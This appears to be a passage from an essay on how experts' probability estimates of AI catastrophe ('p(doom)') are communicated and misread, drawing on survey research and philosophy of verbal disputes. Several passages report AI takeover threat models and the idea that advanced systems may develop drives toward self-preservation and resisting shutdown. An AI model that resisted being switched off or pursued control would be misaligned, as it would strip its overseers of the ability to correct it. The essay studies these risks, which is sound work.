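Some people who have no idea how likely something is apparently think "fifty-fifty" and write 50. In surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many people answered 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies, in which the extra 50s came from questions that let people write any number and vanished when people could see a scale with the possible answers marked on it. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*,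 therefore looked for ways to redistribute the extra 50s before anyone used the answers in calculations.

Alexander thinks that someone who knows nothing should say 50%, and these respondents roughly followed this advice. But others then read the answer as a real estimate. The strategist who told CNBC there was a 50/50 chance that AI would destroy humanity may have meant that he didn't know, and viewers had no way to tell.

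Answers of 50% that mean "no idea" can also distort a survey's average. If nine people say 5% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 9.5%, though the median is still 5%. On one of the extinction questions in Grace's survey, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. Some of that gap may come from people who meant "no idea", although sincere high estimates would have the same effect.

Researchers who put a version of that question to the audience at a Harvard event got much higher answers. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from Grace's results partly to the kind of people who attend such an event, and partly to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI. The audience chose from bands, which should discourage the habit of writing 50, but people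 with no idea may still choose the band centred on 50.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and asked whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. Surveys of p(doom) could easily include the same follow-up question.

### Precise numbers and stated doubts

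Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people have a "strong cognitive bias" toward seeing quantified risk estimates as more valid than qualitative ones. The best-known experiments on this subject test the slightly different question of whether precise numbers impress people more than round ones.

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two experiments in 2014 on how people interpret precise numbers. In the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers saw other people's answers to geography questions and judged how confident those people were. They thought someone who answered "20.85 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "21 miles". In the second, 163 people (a figure from InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers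 = more investment confidence*) guessed the prices of household goods with help from an audience. They preferred advisers who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested prices like $60.

If the result carries over, Hubinger's ">10%" and Bengio's 20% should sound less confident than the superforecasters' 0.38%. That impression would be misleading, because the second decimal place of 0.38% comes from taking the median of many people's guesses.

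According to Zhang and Schwarz (2013), precision stops influencing listeners once they doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* adds that precision may suggest expertise unless it seems unwarranted. A precise p(doom) should therefore do little to impress AI ethics researchers who distrust the AI companies. Their complaint makes more sense as a worry about other people, who might trust a senior scientist and be impressed.

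Safety researchers who want to sound less certain can mention their doubts, and how they do it matters. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others also saw a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

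| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

When the researchers pooled the four experiments, the sentence reduced trust in the number by more than half a standard deviation, while the range reduced it by only about a seventh of one. The word "estimated" had no effect, since people who read it didn't notice that the figure was uncertain. The team then varied a live BBC News story about unemployment and questioned 1,531 readers. Adding a range made the figure seem less certain but didn't affect trust.

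Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same among 10,519 people in twelve countries who were shown the share of older COVID patients needing hospital care. Results were similar among 2,309 people in Britain who were shown projections of future deaths. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran twelve studies in which people could win money by choosing well between their own forecast and an adviser's. In eleven of the studies, people were at least slightly more likely to follow an adviser who gave a confidence interval.

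*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies of environmental risks in which a quarter to a half of participants thought a range made the government seem honest and competent, while 8% to 20% thought it made the government seem dishonest and incompetent. People who already distrust AI companies may well react like the second group.

Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton, in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and said that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". The experiments suggest that people would have kept more trust in his number if he had given a range, such as "5% to 40%", instead of calling it a gut feeling. But if a number really does come from gut feeling, people are right to trust it less, so keeping an audience's trust is a poor reason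 for choosing a format.

A range can also fail to convey how unsure the speaker is. When van der Bles and her colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people didn't see the figure as any more or less uncertain, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. A listener might therefore hear "between 2% and 20%" much as they would hear "between 9% and 11%". All the ranges in these studies were for quantities that somebody had measured or could measure, and none were ranges of probabilities for an event that can happen only once.

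### What "unlikely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives each of its probability words an official meaning. The US intelligence community does the same, but the two sets of meanings don't match.

| Word | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | above 66% | 55–80% |
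| Very likely | above 90% | 80–95% |

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability words as the panel intends. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that people read eight sentences from the panel's reports and gave numbers for the words. When readers had a link to the official table, only 27% of their answers on average were consistent with it. They clicked on the link about one time in eight. When the numbers appeared in brackets after the word, consistency rose to 40%. Part of the problem may be that the panel's categories overlap, since anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely".

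Wintle and her colleagues repeated the experiment with 924 people and sentences from American intelligence reports. The average match with the official meanings was 32% without any help and 66% with the numbers in brackets. Links and pop-up notes helped much less. The order of the words and numbers probably matters too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study in which people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of outcomes at the extreme end of what was possible or beyond it, while people who read "20% chance (unlikely)" didn't.

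On the IPCC's scale, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is "unlikely", and on the intelligence scale it is "very unlikely". Doctors might even call it "rare". *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies of such words, found that people take "rare" to mean about 10% on average. An AI ethics researcher who says "extinction by AI is very unlikely" and a safety researcher who says "there's a 10% chance" could therefore argue despite having the same credence.

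If AI ethics and AI safety researchers argued over whether an outcome was "unlikely" or "a small possibility", they would be arguing partly because the two phrases draw attention to different things. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the second, people took both phrases to mean roughly 20%. When they completed a sentence saying that a flood was "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why it wouldn't happen. When the flood was "a small possibility", 80% chose a reason why it would. When a scientist called a temperature rise "unlikely" in a discussion, 48% of people thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility".

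In their fifth experiment, they showed 802 people one of four versions of a forecast, attributed to the IPCC, that global warming might reach 3°C. People who read "10–33%" and people who read "a small probability" both focused on the chance that it would happen. Compared with people who read "unlikely", both groups thought that more scientists agreed with the forecast. This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about numbers, because the positively worded phrase did as well as the percentage. Hubinger might have sounded just as authoritative if he had written of "a real chance".

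However, the four groups were about equally concerned. If that holds for AI, the choice between "10%" and "unlikely" will affect whether people think experts agree and what they talk about next, but not how frightened they are. The 10–33% range is only a little above the standard example, so the comparison is closer than most in this field.

### Khan's 15% and Christiano's "high risk"

When Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor were astonished. She may have been comparing herself with different people. Juanchich and her colleagues mention an earlier finding that people tend to call a 30% chance "unlikely" after somebody says 50%, but "a chance" after somebody says 10%. Khan's 15% would have been optimistic at the Harvard event, where the median was around 50%, but it is three times the median in Grace's survey and about forty times the superforecasters'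 figure.

Khan gave a number, so readers who disliked her label could ignore it. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI systems from human feedback and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave no number when he opened three evenings of lectures in Toronto that November. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the lectures for Forbes Australia as a three-year alarm bell. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, which he put first because he thought it mattered most. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that stopping them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US military.

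Christiano did give a figure for a shorter period, which Constantin (2026) reports in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If the chance were 10% in each of the three years, the chance over all three would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. He may expect the danger to grow, which would make his three-year figure higher. But 27% is "unlikely" on both official scales, which hardly anyone who heard "high risk" would have guessed.

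Neither description is wrong, because "risk" usually covers both how bad an outcome would be and how probable it is. A surgeon may therefore call an operation with a 10% death rate high-risk. But listeners who take "high risk" to mean "more likely than not" will think a researcher who uses the phrase about an AI takeover is predicting one. Wintle and her colleagues note that how people interpret such words depends partly on how severe the consequences are, so interpretations should vary even more than usual when the subject is extinction.

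Vague words also become vaguer when combined. Christiano went on to call it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover. A listener who takes "high" to mean 27% and "reasonably likely" to mean 50% will put the chance of both at about 14%, while one who takes each to mean 70% will put it at 49%. Vague words also make it hard to tell whether someone has changed their mind. In September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. "High risk" sounds worse, but the wording doesn't show whether his credence rose between September and November.

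### Listeners whom nobody has tested

The participants in these experiments were pedestrians, students, newspaper readers and members of online panels. None of the researchers set out to recruit people who work on AI ethics or AI safety. Grace's survey reached people who work on AI, but respondents gave their own probabilities and were not asked how they interpret other people's.

Training might protect both groups from the simplest mistakes. A computer scientist is unlikely to think that a 10% chance of extinction means that 10% of people will die. But training in statistics may encourage a different mistake, looking for the data behind the number. No experiment described here tested for that. Safety researchers who use credences daily may also overestimate how many listeners share the habit, much as the Dutch forecasters seem to have done.

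The largest recent experiments on AI warnings tested headlines without probabilities. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and the headlines about catastrophe didn't distract them from present harms. This is relevant to ethics researchers' fear that p(doom) crowds out their subject, but the experiments can't show what effect a number like Hubinger's 10% had.

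### Reporting likelihood and confidence separately

American intelligence analysts had this problem in 1951, when they wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA office that produced such estimates, had meant about a 65% chance, and was alarmed to learn that an official had assumed a much lower one. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

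In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed fixed meanings for words such as "probable". "Probable" would mean about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with some leeway, so a 10% chance would count as "almost certainly not". Many of Kent's colleagues disliked the idea. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists who studied the fifty-fifties, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that analysts are still largely reluctant to be so explicit. He added that imprecise climate forecasts had let readers infer more confidence than the scientists intended.

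Kent's scale covers only likelihood, not the weight of evidence. Under current American intelligence standards, analysts may express the weight of evidence separately, as high, moderate or low confidence in a judgement. They must not state confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

The IPCC also has two scales. Its authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. When they can quantify the uncertainty, they may add a likelihood. Applied to AI, this might produce "unlikely (10–33%), with low confidence". Climate scientists have a large body of evidence to rate, but experts on AI would first have to agree on which evidence counts.

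Tests of these formats have mostly covered the likelihood scale and not the confidence scale. Budescu's and Wintle's experiments show that people understand likelihood words better with numbers beside them. Juanchich's results suggest that readers may not keep the two scales apart. In one experiment, people who read that a temperature rise was "unlikely" thought the forecast had less scientific evidence behind it than did people who read that there was "a small possibility" of one. They were drawing conclusions about confidence from a word that is only supposed to describe likelihood. An official might likewise take "unlikely" in a statement about p(doom) as a sign that the research is poor.

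The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser think that "confidence" is itself too vague. In 2018 they divided it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable people could hold, and how much the estimate might change with new information. An estimate can be strong on one of these and weak on another, as when two experts agree on 10% only because they rely on the same flimsy report.

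In one experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that each of the three separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In another, people with little forecasting experience could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to report a p(doom) responsibly, although the experiments covered security and politics, not extinction.

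Lewis's proposal to state an estimate's resilience covers only the last of their three dimensions. A safety researcher could cover all three in ordinary language by saying, for example, "I'd say 10%. There are no past cases to go on, and sensible people I know say anything from 1% to 50%. If we could reliably control the next generation of models, I'd halve my number."

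## How much of the disagreement is verbal

A verbal dispute exists only because people use a word in different senses. A safety researcher who fully explains a probability estimate will prevent some misunderstandings, but an AI ethics researcher could understand every word and still object, so their dispute is not entirely verbal.

The philosopher William James gave the best-known example of a verbal dispute in 1907. A man walks round a tree with a squirrel on its trunk, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, but the argument ends once everyone notices that "going round" has two meanings. The man goes round the squirrel if the phrase means passing from the north of it to the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

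### Banning the disputed word

Most words are harder to separate into distinct senses than "going round". The philosopher Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), therefore proposes a test that doesn't depend on defining the word. The two sides stop using it and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. If they find one that is part of the original dispute, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal; otherwise, it probably was. For example, people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree, without the word "murderer", about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But if people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they may find that they agree about everything.

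Disagreement over the new sentence has to be part of the original dispute, since people who argue about p(doom) disagree about many other things. Chalmers's rough criterion is that if the two sides came to agree that the new sentence was true, they would agree that the old one was true, and if they came to agree that the new one was false, they would agree that the old one was false.

The same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real dispute between another, so the test has to be run on particular people. Chalmers also warns that a few words may be so basic that nobody can restate the dispute without them. "Probability" doesn't seem to be one of these, because Ana and Ben could restate their disagreement about an AI disaster as a disagreement about the price of a ticket.

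### Arguing about what a word should mean

Some disputes about words are worth having. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) gives the example of two cooks who taste the same chilli. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes but disagree about how hot food should be before they call it spicy. The answer matters because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy usually stop adding spice.

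Plunkett and Sundell call a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation when people argue for a way of using a word by using it that way themselves. For example, two people might know everything about the racehorse Secretariat's speed and victories and still argue about whether he was an athlete. They think such disputes are very common and that people often don't notice they are having one.

A metalinguistic negotiation is easy to confuse with a misunderstanding. The difference, according to Rudolph (2023) in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, is that a misunderstanding ends once each side learns what the other means, whereas a negotiation continues.

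The disagreement between Masrani and Alexander can be read partly as a negotiation over how to use the word "probability." Masrani knows that Alexander uses it for a degree of belief, but he still objects to using the same word for the risks from both AI and volcanoes. The choice of word matters because officials can put a figure they accept as a probability into their cost-benefit calculations.

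The two communities also use "safety" differently. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that using the word only for the risk of extinction implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people it affects. An ethics researcher who calls wrongful arrests a safety problem knows how the other community uses the word, but wants a share of the benefits that come with it, such as a place at an AI safety summit.

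### Four ways to restate the 10%

Researchers can test whether a disagreement over "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years" is verbal by restating the sentence without the words "10% chance". They can replace those words with a betting rate, a frequency, a claim about evidence or a recommendation to governments.

A bet can't measure someone's credence in extinction because nobody could collect, but a choice between two dangers can. Suppose someone could cancel either the danger of extinction by AI within ten years or a machine that will kill everyone if a ten-sided die lands on 1. A person with a credence of 0.1 in extinction by AI wouldn't mind which they cancelled. Hubinger, whose figure is above 10%, should cancel the danger from AI. Omaar, who compared that danger to physicists making a black hole, would surely cancel the machine. They disagree about which choice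 is wiser, so their dispute is not merely verbal. Wolfe, who said he didn't know his probabilities on extinction, might have no preference, so this test doesn't show that he and Hubinger disagree.

The frequency version of Hubinger's 10% is "in ten out of every hundred cases like this one, AI kills everyone within ten years." Hubinger has never claimed to know of a hundred such cases, and his critics say there are none. Both sides would reject the sentence and still argue about the 10%, so by Chalmers's criterion the frequency is not part of their dispute. A critic who objected only that nobody had counted such cases would not disagree with Hubinger.

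As a claim about evidence, the example means that people in 2026 have as much reason to expect extinction by AI within ten years as to expect a 1 from a ten-sided die. The two sides clearly disagree about this claim, and the critics also differ among themselves. LeCun thinks there is almost no reason to expect extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify any particular figure, so they would object to a comparison with a die of any number of sides.

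"Reason" and "evidence" might be ambiguous too, and Chalmers recommends repeating the test on any doubtful word in the new sentence. Some people count only observations as evidence. Safety researchers also count arguments, such as the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal would do better if nobody could switch it off. Without the word "evidence", the question is whether that argument should make people more worried before anyone has seen such a system escape control. Many safety researchers would say yes, and critics who regard the scenario as fantasy would say no, so the dispute remains after the test is repeated.

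The recommendation might be that governments should limit the training of larger models to prevent extinction. Many listeners will hear such advice in Hubinger's sentence, although it contains none. People disagree about the advice, but they don't always divide into the same sides as they do over the number. Bourgon wanted the same policy whether the chance was 50% or 17%, and Bristow and colleagues report that the two communities support many of the same policy proposals. Two people could agree on a policy and still disagree about the 10%, so the recommendation fails Chalmers's criterion as well. The dispute over policy is separate, though people often conduct it by arguing about the number.

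A recommendation also needs information that the 10% doesn't contain. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compared AI with asteroids. The natural baseline for asteroid risk is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect them. Even climate change has a baseline, since a company with no incentive to cut emissions can ignore them. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Anyone who uses the 10% to defend a policy has to explain how much safety work it already assumes.

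| "10% chance" replaced with | Do the two sides still differ? | What they differ about |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two dangers | Yes, if both have a settled view | How worried to be |
| A frequency | No, both reject the claim | Nothing |
| A claim about evidence | Yes | Whether the evidence supports 10%, a much lower figure or no figure |
| A recommendation to governments | Often, but along different lines | What to do, which the 10% doesn't settle |

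In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor praised it as "admirably blunt" for leaving numbers out but said they strongly disagreed with its substance, so their objections were not only about the use of numbers.

### What dissolves

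Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, so that part of the dispute disappears. In a note at the end of their essay, they say they object to estimates of extinction by AI on empirical grounds, not in principle, because they find the estimates unreliable and unjustified. They accept that this could change but don't expect it to. They also hold policymakers, not forecasters, responsible for misusing the forecasts.

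Both sides also agree that a number proves nothing by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor write that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence. Alexander agrees that a number is not an argument, so a critic who tells him this is repeating his own view.

Some disagreements about "doom" are also verbal. Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered versions, such as "doom₁" for extinction and "doom₂" for any catastrophe on a comparable scale. Kokotajlo did much the same when he gave 20% for extinction and about 70% for some sort of catastrophe. Two people who had each heard only one of these figures might argue about how pessimistic he was, although both had heard him correctly.

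Agreement can be verbal too. Field surveyed 111 people in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two answers are consistent, since a danger can be both real and exaggerated. But a campaigner who quotes the 77% as support for Hubinger's view would be counting some people who think views like his are overstated.

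### What the experts disagree about

Field's survey also helps explain why people who understand the question give such different answers. Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could turn them off if they behaved badly. The other saw future AI as more like an agent, and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

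Unlike the dispute about whether Pluto is a planet, a dispute about whether AI is a "tool" or an "agent" is more than verbal by Chalmers's test, because people still disagree when neither word is used. Survey respondents rated the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answer was 1.29 among safety researchers, 2.71 among people in industry and 2.93 among academics.

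The least concerned respondents also knew least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Teaching people the vocabulary might therefore reduce the disagreement. But the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, and a sceptic could attribute their concern to that. The sample was also small. Only a tenth of the 1,090 people invited took part, and about ten of those who did were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

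*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a much larger analysis, examined arguments instead of survey answers. It used language models to break down arguments about AI that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast up to March 2026. The models split each argument into premises and sorted these into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The analysis then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk in pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of 9,182 pairs. For these pairs, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if all the others were settled.

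| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Guests disagreed mostly about how AI would develop and what would follow. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and describe current systems similarly. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. When guests discussed AI companions, by contrast, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, and more of the disagreement was about values and what counts as a genuine relationship.

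The 4% share of root disagreements attributed to definitions is probably too low. The models searched for incompatible claims about the same proposition, so they could easily miss two guests using "superintelligence" for different things. They also had to infer the roughly 40% of definitional premises that guests left unstated. But even if the true share were three times as high, it would be only about an eighth.

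Evidence from direct discussion also suggests that the disagreement is not mainly verbal. The Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. According to Koçak and colleagues, months of structured work among small groups of opposing experts produced little convergence, and the experts differed more over causes and forecasts than over morality. If the participants had mainly been misunderstanding each other, months of discussion should have brought their views closer together.

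None of these studies was designed to compare AI ethics researchers with AI safety researchers. Field's categories were academics, industry and safety, and the podcast analysis compared optimists with pessimists. An ethics researcher who thinks that AI companies are doing great damage now and that superintelligence is a fantasy fits neither of the last two groups. The closest comparison comes from Bristow and colleagues, who used the two communities' writings. They think one root difference is how likely each community considers it that AI will escape human control. The safety community expects this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while the ethics community thinks the probability is negligible for the foreseeable future. They stress that these are stereotypes that many individuals don't fit.

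### Who has to prove what

Two people could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about what a government may do in response. Suppose both accept that nobody can show whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.01%. One thinks a government should limit the training of larger models until somebody can show that the chance is small. The other thinks it should leave companies alone until somebody can show that the chance is large. Both can explain their positions without the word "probability", so agreeing on a definition of it would not settle their disagreement.

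In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they examine only the reasons forecasts might be too high. They find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, but their main point is that high estimates are the ones people use to argue for restrictions. They say low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them that way. Their rule therefore follows from a view about liberty and would apply to either side, whereas Price bases the opposite rule on a view about how much there is to lose.

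Narayanan and Kapoor accept a lower standard when less is at stake. They think forecasts of AI's progress could help governments prepare for economic disruption, where it matters less whether every reasonable person accepts the justification. The dispute is therefore partly one of degree. A safety researcher could ask how good an explanation would have to be to justify, say, compulsory testing of the largest models, which would burden companies but not ban anything. The answer might show that the two sides are closer than their arguments about p(doom) suggest.

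The reader who told Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty affects both sides also questioned their preference for policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked whether such policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high. That would be a fairer test of a policy meant to suit a range of estimates, and it doesn't require anyone to choose a number.

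The remaining question is whether governments may rely on a private estimate when they coerce the public. Citizens often obey rules based on expert judgements they couldn't check themselves, but somebody outside the government usually can check them. A safety researcher may reply that a government facing an unprecedented danger can't wait for such a check. An ethics researcher may answer that governments have used emergencies to justify surveillance, and that the people under surveillance rarely helped decide what counted as an emergency. They disagree about power and trust, and would disagree in the same way about a warning that contained no percentage.

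### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Many AI ethics researchers object to p(doom) because they think it draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Bristow and colleagues list several versions of this complaint, including that talk of extinction diverts money, students and regulators' attention, and that it puts people from one narrow group into influential positions. Safety researchers complain in turn that working only on present harms could be futile if AI later causes a catastrophe.

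In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument in steps. The first premise is that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems. The second is that these four effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it distracts anyone.

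Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any stage of the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Technology executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the risks of their products. The Californian governor who rejected the bill on catastrophic risk also signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite evidence that search interest in AI ethics grew or held steady and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding.

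The paper finds the claim that extinction talk has distracted people largely unsupported. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI systems, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party. Even if funding for AI ethics held steady, it may be lower than it would have been without the warnings, and nobody can observe that alternative. Critics who make the claim face the same problem, and they often give no figures.

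Chalmers's test is also useful for "distraction", because the word can refer to competition for public concern, for time on political agendas or for technical effort. When Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about catastrophe, the readers' concern about present harms didn't fall. But ministers who spend an hour of a summit on extinction can't also spend it on discrimination. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit emphasised extinction, though they think this is natural for an international meeting, which deals with global problems. They also concede that some technical work competes. Someone worried about present harms might give priority to removing bias from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about public concern and more plausible as a claim about agendas, though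 a few examples don't show how much time present harms have lost.

How much such a loss would matter depends partly on its probability. Among eight billion people, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. At 10%, almost anyone who cares about present victims would want ministers to spend a good deal of time on extinction, if only because those victims would die too. At one in a million, wrongful arrests and lost benefits could reasonably come first. Bristow and colleagues think this difference in credence drives much of the argument about resources, but they also describe a separate difference in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Between the two probabilities,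 people could agree on the number and still disagree about how ministers should spend their time.

### Whether calling a dispute verbal takes sides

An AI ethics researcher might distrust this procedure. People who call the dispute verbal often say that ethics researchers have mistaken a credence for a measurement. If that were the full explanation, ethics researchers would only need to learn the right definition, and safety researchers could keep publishing percentages. The political objection, that numbers give some people power over others, would be dismissed as a confusion.

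The worry that calling a dispute verbal favors one side has some basis. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Ending a dispute suits whoever is content with the present practice. Chalmers himself allows that words can matter a great deal in politics. A philosopher may distinguish two senses of "torture", but whether the public applies the word to an act can greatly change attitudes to it. The word "probability" is less dramatic, but it also has effects that remain after it is defined.

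Rudolph shows why someone can so easily be right that a dispute is "only about words". Suppose a person says that broccoli is a fruit and, when told it has no seeds, replies that they know but disagree with classifying fruit that way. The dispute is now about the word, but only because they made it so, and they are still using the word badly. Rudolph suggests several grounds for criticising such a choice, including that it departs from common usage for no good reason, that it makes moral harms harder to identify, or that the speaker adopted it in bad faith.

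A safety researcher who says "by 10% I only mean my credence" is using probability as forecasters and philosophers have for a long time. This explains what the researcher meant, but the two sides can understand each other and still disagree about how percentages should be used. An ethics researcher can argue that people in powerful companies shouldn't present their credences to the public in the same format as accident statistics. Safety researchers can answer that reserving percentages for things people have counted would make it harder to discuss any danger that has never happened.

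The test also applies to safety researchers, who make a verbal mistake when they take a refusal to give a number as a denial of the danger. But it doesn't remove the political objection, which is easy to state without the disputed words: officials listen more to insiders who offer percentages than to people whom AI systems have harmed. That objection is partly about how officials behave, which researchers could investigate, and partly about whom they ought to listen to.

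The second claim would remain even if the two communities agreed on a vocabulary. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. If everyone at Schumer's forum had agreed to say "credence" instead of "probability", the senators would still have had to decide how much of the meeting to spend on extinction and how much on people like Robert Williams.
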